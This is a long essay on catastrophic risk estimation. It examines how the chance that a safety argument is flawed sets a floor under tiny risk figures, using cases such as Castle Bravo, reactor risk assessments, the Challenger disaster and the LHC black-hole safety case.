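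In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is more than a hundred times older. Kelvin's estimate left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of theory, because the physics of the day was incomplete. If a geologist left out radioactivity now, that would be a failure of the model.

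The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is their example of a model failure. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes were high.

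NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error. Lockheed Martin's software produced output in Imperial units, and the NASA software that used it expected metric ones. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, cite the loss as an example of poor oversight when several organisations share responsibility. Each team's arithmetic could have been correct in its own units. An argument assembled by several groups can therefore go wrong at any handover, even if each group is careful.

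### What the error counts measure

Nobody has a random sample of risk assessments with the mistakes marked, so Ord and colleagues borrowed error rates from other kinds of work.

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 6.3 in 100,000 |
| The same, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top tier (modelled) | 0.1% to 1% |
| Doses of medicine given wrongly in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
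| Statistical results with errors, in *Nature*, and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use that contained errors | about 88% |

The retraction rates come from Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, who used MEDLINE, a database covering more than 5,000 biomedical journals. Ord and colleagues take the modelled range as a sign that P(¬A) is above one in a thousand, probably well above, since journals don't retract every paper with a serious flaw.

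This range may be too pessimistic. About 38% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for reasons other than honest error, mainly misconduct, which Ord and colleagues did not adjust for. Removing that share would lower the range to between 0.06% and 0.6%. The papers were also biomedical, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. I don't think we can use a retraction rate from medicine to determine whether the figure for a physics argument is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

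The dosing figure is estimated from several studies of drug charts, which found errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of those errors involved the dose. Ord and colleagues argue that hospital staff have strong reasons to get doses right, and that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but not enough to lower their error rate by many orders of magnitude. They settle on a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation, which is a reasonable guess.

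The highest rates in the table are the least informative. Most of the errors in the two journals were slips in rounding or copying. The spreadsheet auditors counted any file with at least one error, and a large file has many places for one to occur. If each of a spreadsheet's 500 formulas has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one is.

Most flaws also don't make the conclusion false. A rounding error may be too small to matter, in which case the argument is still sound for its purpose and the error shouldn't count towards P(¬A). A flaw that invalidates the argument does count, even if the conclusion happens to be true, and the fallback probability allows for that possibility. Using the 88% figure as a failure probability therefore counts many harmless errors as failures.

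### Thirty steps

Ord and colleagues also tried building up a failure rate from the length of an argument. They counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues that put the risk from the Brookhaven collider below 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 10^-4)^30 ≈ 0.3%

This assumes the errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, the total is lower, but it can't fall below the 0.01% chance of an error in a single step. At the rate of one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues suggest for a simple calculation, the total would be about 3%.

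They say that a 0.3% chance of a flawed argument would easily overshadow the risk estimate of 2 in a billion, but the added risk exceeds that estimate only if the probability of catastrophe when the argument is flawed is above about 7 in 10 million. Some mistakes also leave the result unchanged, as Dar and colleagues' mistake about 500 million years of safe running did with their bound.

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language, one inference at a time, against stated axioms and definitions. It can remove nearly all the calculation error from the reasoning it covers. The checker could still have a bug, or the formal statement might not mean what its readers think it means, but these are much smaller worries than a slip in a 30-step derivation done by hand.

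Checking the calculations does not show whether the theory and the model are correct. Kelvin could have had a machine-checked proof that his premises implied an Earth 20 to 40 million years old, and his estimate would still have been wrong because the premises were. In the illustration above, perfect calculations would reduce the failure probability from 4.1% to 1.1%, and the remaining 1.1% comes from possible errors in the theory and the model.

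A correct proof about software can rest on an inadequate model of the computer. For nine years, Java's standard library contained a bug in its binary search, an elementary method for finding an item in a sorted list. The bug appeared only with very large lists, because the program added two numbers whose sum could exceed the largest whole number the computer could store. A proof that treats whole numbers as unlimited in size would not reveal the bug.

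In pure mathematics, a theorem is about the definitions themselves, so checking the proof is nearly enough to establish that the theorem is true. A claim about a collider also depends on premises about cosmic rays and strange matter, which a proof assistant cannot verify.

### Physicists' error bars

Measurements in physics provide better evidence than retractions do. Physicists publish a margin of error with each result, usually in standard deviations, and later measurements often show whether the margin was wide enough. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a result will be more than two standard deviations from the truth about 5% of the time, and more than five standard deviations away less than one time in a million.

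In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published 1986) report that Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because of a faulty value for the viscosity of air. They also report that 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other groups of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%.

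Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with newer ones at least four times as precise. About 5% of the old values were off by more than four standard deviations, roughly 700 times as many as the normal distribution predicts. These figures exclude errors of ten standard deviations or more, which Shlyakhter regarded as major mistakes.

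Forecasters did worse. Shlyakhter also examined the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 and a set of US energy projections for 1990. The curve fitted to those errors implies that more than one projection in five would miss by over four standard deviations. The forecasters gave only high and low estimates, so Shlyakhter inferred the standard deviations by assuming that they saw a 68% chance of the true value falling within that range. If they meant the range to have a higher chance of containing the true value, they were even more overconfident.

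*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest of these studies, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared each with others of the same quantity. The table shows how often two measurements disagreed by more than their combined margins of error.

| Type of measurement | Over 2 standard deviations apart | Over 5 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
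| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Different laboratories measuring the same thing | 35% | 12% |
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Physicists care a great deal about the fundamental constants, yet measurements of these constants disagree badly more often than measurements of ordinary particle properties, partly because Newton's gravitational constant is notoriously hard to measure. Most of the comparisons between laboratories were less than 16 years old, so old data don't explain the pattern.

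When researchers found the cause of an error, it was often a reasonable but false assumption. A German team's 1996 value for the gravitational constant was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and the team took eight years to trace this to a plausible but wrong assumption about part of the apparatus. At CERN's previous large collider, currents leaking from nearby railway lines disturbed the magnets for years before anyone identified the source. Other causes were ordinary calculation errors, such as a mistake in a theoretical calculation that shifted the recommended value of the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, by 6.5 standard deviations.

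Large errors occur even in heavily checked measurements. Bailey's best case was a set of measurements of physical standards by leading national laboratories, which shared methods and compared results regularly. Bailey estimated that about one result in a thousand would be off by more than five standard deviations. That rate is far lower than the few per cent in most fields, but about a thousand times higher than the normal distribution predicts. The same laboratories did much worse on chemical analysis. Bailey thinks these rates may be underestimates, because measurements that share a method can agree with each other and all be wrong.

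One of the LHC's own magnet units blew up during a test in 2007 because of a design defect. Johnson recounts that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the defect, and that the director of the American laboratory that built the magnets was "dumbfounded" that they had overlooked a simple balance of forces.

Bailey's one in a thousand matches the failure rate that Ord and colleagues use, but the two figures measure different things. A large measurement error need not invalidate a safety argument that has a wide margin for error. The cosmic-ray argument for the LHC would be barely weaker if the estimated number of cosmic rays were ten times too high. But a mistaken assumption about whether cosmic rays and colliders produce equally dangerous particles could invalidate the argument, and an error bar on the number of cosmic rays would not account for that possibility.

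### Reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident, work out which combinations of further failures would lead to disaster, and add up the probabilities. Unlike a collider safety report, a PRA can be compared with a record of actual disasters.

The first full modern probabilistic risk assessment, the US Reactor Safety Study, estimated the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

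Three accidents are a small sample, so they are decent but not overwhelming evidence that the estimate was too low for the world as a whole. The predicted rate implies about 0.75 accidents over that period and a 4% chance of three or more. The study covered only American reactors, and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

Of these accidents, Benjamin and colleagues consider only Fukushima to have come from a risk that analysts had properly recognised. The study had not allowed for the lack of adequate diagnostic equipment in Three Mile Island's control room, and PRAs did not cover the kind of errors that operators made at Chernobyl. If one counts only Fukushima, the observed rate is one in 15,000, close to the prediction. The study did well on the routes to disaster that it included, but its completeness claim, the premise that it had considered every important route, was false.

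Some later figures were much lower and fit the record much worse. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, tested industry analyses that put the chance of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and counted eight core-damage accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years. Raju concluded that the record rules out those analyses with very high confidence, even after any reasonable allowance for differences in safety standards between regions and over time.

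The count depends on what qualifies as core damage. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives only three to five events. Even with three, an industry figure of one in 100,000 looks too low, because at that rate the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about one in 2,000.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, report that George Apostolakis, then a commissioner at the US nuclear regulator, was concerned that critics were oversimplifying when they compared PRA results with worldwide accident counts. A PRA describes a particular plant, and an accident at an old Soviet reactor is weak evidence about the pumps in a new American one, though it may be better evidence of how often analysts leave things out.

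Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the method is biased towards low figures. To get a number, analysts have to assume that a reactor's protections work independently of the events that start accidents. A flood that cuts off the power supply and disables the backup generators breaks that assumption. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, are more favourable to the method, but they think it has defects, especially in estimating the absolute level of overall risk, and should be combined with statistics from experience. Deciding whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable requires knowing that absolute level.

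### The space shuttle

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's management put the chance of an accident at one in 100,000. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that later probabilistic risk assessments found a risk of roughly one in 100. NASA had largely stopped doing risk analysis because the figures from the early Apollo programme were so alarming. The episode is therefore better evidence against confident assertion than against careful calculation, though the thousandfold gap is often cited against expert risk estimates. A 1983 analysis based on past data had put the risk at about one in 35.

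The shuttle's successful flights could not have settled whether the risk per flight was one in 100 or one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman points out in an appendix to the Presidential Commission's *Report on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that confirming a risk of one in 100,000 would take an inordinate number of tests. Even with a risk of one in 100, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. The one disaster was much stronger evidence, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk is one in 100, but 0.025% if it is one in 100,000.

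Benjamin and colleagues estimated how well a careful analysis would have done. They compared a PRA model from late in the programme, which included the lessons of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters, with a version that left those lessons out. For the period just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the full model gave a risk about five times as high. Engineers had known that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they had underestimated both dangers. The comparison involves some hindsight, since the modellers knew which dangers had turned out to be deadly.

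### From a factor of five to one in a billion

In these engineering records, when analysts did the work properly, the true risk was perhaps four to ten times what they had calculated. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a safety margin based on ratios of this kind. Multiplying a collider risk of one in a billion by ten gives one in 100 million, which few people would worry about. Ord and colleagues' worked example gave one in a million, which is a hundred times higher.

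Benjamin and colleagues treat the hidden risk as a multiple of the known risk, while the formula treats it as a separate amount that need not shrink when the reported figure does. A multiple makes sense for rockets and reactors, because known and unknown faults arise in the same machinery and engineers who are careful about one kind are probably careful about the other. It makes less sense for a collider, where the reported figure is tiny because of a theory about what can happen in nature. If that theory is wrong, there is no reason to expect the true risk to be within a factor of ten of that figure.

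The accident records can't be used to choose between the two approaches when the estimated risk is one in a billion. The reactor estimates tested against them were around one in 20,000 and one in 100,000, and the second matched the records poorly. Testing an estimate of one in a billion this way would take billions of trials, and an experiment that could destroy the planet can't be allowed to fail even once.

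## How likely catastrophe is if the argument fails

Retractions, error bars and reactor accidents give a rough idea of how often arguments fail, but there are no similar records for the fallback probability, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues considered it the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and wrote that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the LHC. The result depends on it as much as on the failure rate, and reasonable guesses about it vary far more.

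### Returning to the earlier estimate

Suppose you put the risk from a machine at one in a thousand, read a safety report, and lower your estimate to one in a billion. If somebody then shows that the report's argument is worthless, you should go back to about one in a thousand, just as Scott Alexander went back to 50% for the election.

Experts are probably more likely to publish a convincing but flawed safety argument for a dangerous machine than for a safe one, so discovering a flaw should raise your estimate of the risk above what it was before you saw the argument. A dangerous machine has no sound safety argument, so everyone who looks for one either gives up or makes a mistake. Suppose experts find a sound argument for 90% of safe machines, and when they can't find one, they have a 10% chance of convincing themselves with a flawed one. They will then publish flawed arguments for 1% of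 safe machines and 10% of dangerous ones, so discovering a flaw should raise an estimate of one in a thousand to about one in a hundred.

You may also have learned things from the report that remain true even if its argument fails, such as the result of a measurement. These could leave you less worried than you were before you read it. The earlier estimate is a reasonable starting point, but you may need to adjust it up or down.

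### The most that an argument can do

If ε is the argument-failure probability and F is the fallback probability, the lower bound on the risk is ε × F. So if F is the estimate you started with, an argument with a one in a thousand chance of failing can lower that estimate by at most a factor of a thousand. The table shows the effect of three fallbacks when ε is one in a thousand and the experts report a risk of one in a billion.

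| Fallback probability | Lowest possible risk (ε × F) | Overall probability | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 13 |

Two people can therefore read the same report, agree on how likely it is to be flawed, and still reach estimates of the risk of catastrophe that differ by a factor of 50,000.

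A more extreme calculation doesn't help much. Johnson reports a talk at Oxford by Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on black holes. Mangano said that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, a certain white dwarf star would have had less than one chance in 10^40 of surviving. That is overwhelming evidence of safety if the astrophysics is right. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that it isn't, 10^-40 lowers the estimate of risk barely more than 10^-10 would.

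*Facts, Values and Quanta* treats a probability of 10^-60 as impossible for all practical purposes, unlike the chance of about 10^-6 that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth in the next 50 years. If an argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the risk of catastrophe is 10^-6 if it fails, then the overall risk is at least 10^-9, far above 10^-60.

### Harmless flaws and reversing flaws

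In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Peter Tait published another the next year. Each proof was wrong, but nobody noticed for 11 years. The theorem itself was true, and the mathematicians who proved it in 1976 used some of Kempe's ideas.

Kempe's mistake was a harmless flaw, because it invalidated his argument but the conclusion was still true. A reversing flaw hides that the conclusion is badly wrong. The Castle Bravo designers made one when they neglected lithium-7, and the explosion was two to four times as large as they had predicted.

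Gwern writes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that harmless flaws, which leave the theorem true, seem to be much more common in mathematics than flaws that hide a false theorem, though he describes the evidence as anecdotal. The two are easy to confuse. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport used to tell audiences that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contained incorrect theorems, but he later corrected this in *Errors in Proofs* to "incorrect proofs or theorems", a much less alarming claim.

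If r is the share of failed arguments that have a reversing flaw, the fallback is

P(X|¬A) = r × P(X|reversing flaw) + (1 − r) × P(X|harmless flaw)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing. A reversing flaw would mean a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a harmless one would leave the risk at one in a billion. If half of all failures are reversing, the fallback (the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails) is 5%, which adds a risk of one in 20,000. If only one failure in 100 is reversing, the fallback is 0.1% and the added risk is one in a million. If one in 10,000 is reversing, the added risk is one in 100 million.

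The estimate can count all flaws or only those that reverse the argument's conclusion, as long as the fallback probability of catastrophe is for the same set of flaws. In the middle case, 10^-3 × 10^-3 for all flaws and 10^-5 × 10^-1 for reversing flaws both give one in a million. Multiplying the rate for all flaws by the fallback for reversing flaws gives one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

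Johnson uses error rates of one in 10 and one in 100 from published papers to suggest an upper limit on the LHC's risk, but adds that a flawed assessment would not necessarily make the collider dangerous. The risk would reach that limit only if every flaw reversed the assessment's conclusion and disaster were then certain.

Mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, which may be why so many of their flawed proofs have true conclusions. The share of reversing flaws in collider arguments therefore depends on how good the other reasons are for thinking colliders safe. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the case against vacuum decay was harmless if their repair holds. The flaw in the 1999 assurance that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole reversed the conclusion about black holes, but so far it has not reversed the conclusion that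 colliders are safe.

### Evidence about the collider

Walter Wagner, who had sued to stop the LHC, told the American satirical news programme *The Daily Show* in 2009 that if something can happen but won't necessarily happen, "the best guess is 1 in 2". In *Mathematical Illiteracy*, Schneier (2009) said this might be the stupidest risk assessment he had ever seen. A physics blog post, *The Daily Show on probability theory*, used the clip to illustrate how tricky it is to choose the right starting probability.

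Wagner's rule contradicts itself. It gives a one in two chance that the collider will destroy the Earth. But if you apply it separately to vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes, and treat them as independent, the chance of at least one disaster is seven in eight.

It is more useful to ask what would have to happen for a black hole to destroy the Earth. The LHC could make one only if there were extra dimensions of the right kind. The hole would then have to fail to evaporate, stay inside the Earth, and grow fast enough to matter. It might grow too slowly. Johnson reports that in Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a hole would take billions of years to become a threat if spacetime has nine or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if it has five.

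If each of these four conditions has a one in five chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the fallback for black holes is 0.16%. That is almost exactly 0.15%, the level Ord and colleagues said it would be "overly bold" to go below without a substantive argument. If each has a one in ten chance, the fallback is 0.01%. So for black holes, the argument they asked for may not need to be very strong, but it would still leave out strangelets, vacuum decay and any mechanism that nobody has thought of.

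How an argument fails also matters. In the comments on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, one reader points out that string theory, which led people to suggest that microscopic black holes might form, also predicts that they evaporate. If the theory is nonsense, there is much less reason to expect the holes in the first place. This is a good point if the whole theory fails, but it doesn't help if the theory is right about the holes and wrong about evaporation.

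The record of comparable events can be a good guide when it includes near misses. Another commenter quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman on a paper that put the chance of a tied US presidential election at around 10^-90 by treating the probability of each vote as if it were known exactly. But fewer than 100,000 votes in one state decided the 2000 election, and Gelman reckoned that an exact tie is about 100,000 times less likely than a margin that small. If one election in 20 is that close, the chance of a tie is about one in two million.

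Colliders have had no near misses of this kind, such as a strangelet that destroyed only a laboratory, so we can't test their risk estimates against smaller, more common disasters, as Ord and colleagues recommend. We have only the record of earlier accelerators that did no harm. Suppose 30 of them had each reached new energies. If each had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of no disasters would have been 4%, so the record is decent evidence against a fallback above 10%. It is almost no help in telling whether the fallback is 1% or one in a million, and Tegmark and Bostrom's selection effect weakens the evidence further.

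Some evidence of safety can hold even if part of the argument is wrong. *Extinction of the human species* cites the astronomer Martin Rees for the view that the most favoured theories imply no risk from collider experiments, while alternative theories allow a catastrophe. If the favoured theories are wrong, cosmic rays still provide some evidence of safety, because they have been colliding with things all along, whatever the correct theory is. But the LHC's safety report already relies on cosmic rays. If A means that the whole report is sound, then ¬A includes cases where the cosmic-ray argument fails too. It would be inconsistent to count that argument in the report's favour when estimating the probability of ¬A, and then assume it still holds when estimating the probability of catastrophe given ¬A.

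Expert opinion was nearly unanimous, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. John Ellis told the same programme that nobody with expertise in physics or astrophysics "thinks there is the slightest risk", as Physics World reported. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, however, argued that the black hole scenario could not be ruled out, in a paper Johnson describes. Rees had given an upper limit of one in 50 million, but after Ellis contacted him, he stated that he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. CERN's chief science officer told the *New Yorker* that the laboratory instructed its officials to call the probability zero rather than very small. Public statements made under such an instruction are weaker evidence of what each physicist thinks.

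These experts were also answering a different question. The fallback is the probability they would give to catastrophe after learning that the safety report was wrong. If their confidence came from the report, they should then become less confident. Ellis's remark that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion" suggests that their confidence had another source, which makes the reviews less credible but is some reason to set a lower fallback. But Ellis also said that the answer always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument, so a flaw in that argument should change a lot of minds.

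### Dropping a pencil

One objection is that if a tiny chance of destroying the world is enough to stop a collider, it might be enough to stop anything, even dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove is safe. An argument that prohibits dropping pencils is clearly flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses from the two choices cancel out.

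The reply is right about pencils, because a decision depends on the difference between the risk of acting and the risk of not acting, and there is no reason to think either risk is larger. But it can't reassure anyone about the collider, because physicists have described how running the machine might cause a disaster and nobody has described how leaving it off might cause one. Ord and colleagues apply their reply only to events with no plausible way of causing a disaster.

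Some physicists made the collider's risk sound like the pencil's. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". This is true in the sense that quantum mechanics gives almost anything some chance of happening. Johnson calls it a straw man. The critics wanted to stop the LHC because of a particular object that, according to published theories, it might make, not because of the general strangeness of quantum mechanics.

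But anyone can invent a mechanism, and if every invented mechanism counts, the pencil problem returns. This is usually called Pascal's mugging, in which claims with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes could dominate every decision. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern.

A mechanism for catastrophe also deserves more weight if it came from ordinary research than if someone thought it up to win an argument about safety. The prediction that the LHC could produce black holes came from ordinary research. Ord and colleagues found no theory paper on these black holes that treated them as a hazard, and one of the teams that predicted them in 2001 hoped to use them to test Hawking radiation.

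Running the collider could also make extinction less likely. Stephen Hawking called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". This mechanism is vague compared with a black hole, but it would only have to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million to balance a one in a million risk from running the collider. An effect that small would be equally hard to show or rule out.

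### When to trust a tiny probability

Ord and colleagues accept that some tiny probabilities can be trusted. They note that if we couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, we couldn't run lotteries. We can calculate a ticket's chance of winning because someone is certain to win, every ticket is equally likely to be drawn, and we know how many tickets there are.

Even lottery odds can be wrong in ways that don't cancel out. One of Alexander's readers points out that Bob, in the lottery with a billion players, may have misheard "million" as "billion". A 1% chance of that raises his chance of winning from one in a billion to about 11 in a billion. In a footnote to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander adds that the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot. People can trust the figure when they are certain of the number of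 tickets and the rules, and repeated draws let them check both.

*Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about two hidden bombs. One explodes if certain numbers come up in a lottery. The other explodes if the worst horse in a race wins by ten furlongs, a very weak football team beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the queen of England spontaneously says a sentence in Polish. The odds against each bomb exploding are fourteen million to one. Pritchard argues that the lottery bomb is riskier because its numbers could easily come up.

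Pritchard stipulates the odds, but a real bomb disposal team would have to estimate them, and should probably worry more about the second bomb. They could calculate the lottery odds exactly, but would have to guess the odds for the horse, the football team and the queen. If there is a 1% chance that the guess is wrong, and a one in 100,000 chance of an explosion if it is, this adds one in ten million to the risk, which is more than the original figure.

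Financial models have produced even less believable numbers. In 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described the start of the financial crisis as a "25 standard deviation event". On a normal distribution, the chance of that is less than one in 10^137. In *I often think it's comical*, Kay calls this the Viniar fallacy, after the officer. The fallacy is to treat a model's probability as a description of the world without asking whether the model is any good.

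An estimate of the collider's risk is more like the financial model's estimate than the lottery odds. It doesn't come from counting equally likely outcomes, and nobody can check it against a long series of draws.

### Acting on guesses

Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejects the use of such numbers altogether. Crease distinguishes "established" probabilities, such as those for coin tosses and human mortality, from "fictive or subjective" ones, such as those for collider disasters. The first kind rest on sound principles and data about how often things happen, while people calculate the second from assumptions that may be false. Crease writes that it would be "folly" to let the second kind guide our actions. Somebody could surely make up a theory on which poetry has a non-zero chance of driving people to mass murder, Crease argues, but it would be insane to ban poets because of it.

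Crease's distinction is a convincing reply to a poet and painter who had warned that "unknown unknowns" at the LHC might destroy the world. But if subjective probabilities can't justify stopping the machine, the reassuring figures can't justify running it, because they are subjective too. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in a billion depends on assumptions about strangelets, and nobody has data on how often colliders destroy planets.

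*Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities. Whoever switches the machine on is acting as if the risk were small enough, even if they refuse to give a number.

A better objection is that the guesses are too loose to be useful. "One in a thousand" often just means "very unlikely", and someone who says it may have no way to tell one in a thousand from one in a million. In the table above, the first gives 6,500 expected deaths and the second gives 13. The right response is to try a range of guesses and see whether the decision changes. The guess is good enough unless the decision does change, as it might for the LHC, in which case the guess needs more work.

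Crease also worries about the research that would be lost. Opponents of vaccines or mobile phones can always appeal to dangers that nobody has ruled out, and Crease thinks investigating the world is far safer than not investigating it. Particle physics has given us medical proton therapy, and the World Wide Web came out of the planning for the LHC. Banning every experiment until somebody proved it safe would be a disaster. But the formula gives only a probability, which people can weigh against the experiment's benefits. With a fallback of one in a million, a modest medical benefit could outweigh the 13 expected deaths, at least if future generations are left out.

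Adrian Kent, who sharply criticised the collider safety reports, also warns against being "paralysed by each and every new risk hypothesis". Before giving much weight to an estimate of expected deaths, he wants a confident lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses that might matter as much or more (Kent 2025, *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*).

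The LHC's critics can say that the risk is at least ε × F, but they would have trouble using this lower bound because the evidence about colliders supports an upper limit on F much better than a lower one. The four conditions for a black hole disaster might give an F of one in 600 or one in a billion. Ord and colleagues wanted an interdisciplinary group to work on the missing numbers before the collider ran. This was a more modest request than a shutdown, and it would have cost very little for a laboratory whose 2014 budget was 1.1 billion Swiss francs.

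## How independent arguments and outside review reduce the chance of failure

A laboratory that can't settle the fallback probability can still make its safety case less likely to fail, for example by finding a second argument for the same conclusion. The case then fails only if both arguments do. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the worry that their reasoning makes every safety case hopeless. No argument can reduce the probability of failure to zero, but a second one may make it low enough to accept.

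### Two arguments with a shared flaw

Suppose two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Arguments about the same machine usually have something in common, such as a theory, a data set or an author. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would ruin both. This accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each argument's 1%, and the other 0.9 come from flaws of its own. The chance that both fail is then

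0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 900. The shared flaw causes only a tenth of each argument's failures, but it makes the pair about eleven times as likely to fail as an independent pair. A third argument with the same shared flaw would bring the figure to about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred more would leave it there. By then it would be better to check the shared assumption than to look for more arguments.

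Even a fully separate second argument lowers the risk by less than it lowers the failure probability. In the earlier example, one machine in a thousand is dangerous. Experts find a sound safety argument for 90% of the safe machines, and when they can't find one, they mistakenly accept a flawed argument 10% of the time. Suppose two teams work separately on the same machine and both report that it is safe.

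| | One team reports it safe | Two teams report it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every argument is flawed | 1.1% | 0.013% |
| Fallback probability | 1% | 9% |
| Overall probability | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 83,000 |

The second report cuts the probability of argument failure by a factor of about 80 but the risk by a factor of only 9. The risk falls less because any argument that a dangerous machine is safe is flawed, so two flawed arguments are stronger evidence of danger than one. The reduction in risk depends on how often a team wrongly concludes that a dangerous machine is safe, which in this example is one time in ten.

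### Three arguments about black holes

The best collider example of stacked arguments is *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), on which CERN based its case about black holes. Ord and colleagues read the paper as three successive arguments, each covering part of the gap left by the one before.

The decay argument is that any black hole made by the LHC would evaporate in about 10^-27 seconds. Hawking's original derivation relied on assumptions that appear to be invalid, but several later derivations avoid them and reach the same result. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay, because an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law prevents the decay of a black hole made from ordinary particles.

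The discharge argument assumes that the holes are stable. Most would start with a charge, because they form from charged particles. If a cosmic ray made a stable charged hole, the hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth, or inside the Sun if it were too heavy for the Earth to stop. The Earth and the Sun have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, so stable charged holes can't be dangerous. A hole is a threat only if it loses its charge. The survival of the Earth and the Sun doesn't rule out that danger, because neutral holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through them, while some made by the LHC might stay in the Earth. But the process that would remove the charge relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a hole loses its charge but doesn't evaporate.

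The dense-star argument deals with the case in which the holes are both stable and neutral. The LHC could make them only if gravity is unusually strong at short range, and their growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity returns to normal. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to become dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside white dwarfs and destroyed them in far less than a billion years, but astronomers observe white dwarfs older than that. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions throughout, using the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in the stars.

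Evaporation and loss of charge depend on much the same physics, so the two arguments aren't independent. Here that dependence makes the case for safety stronger, because the danger comes from a black hole that loses its charge but doesn't evaporate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that physicists are wrong about evaporation. If the loss of charge were an unrelated process, it would almost certainly still happen, and the discharge argument would be worthless. But if nine out of ten mistakes about evaporation would also prevent the loss of charge, the chance of a stable neutral hole is only 1 in 10,000.

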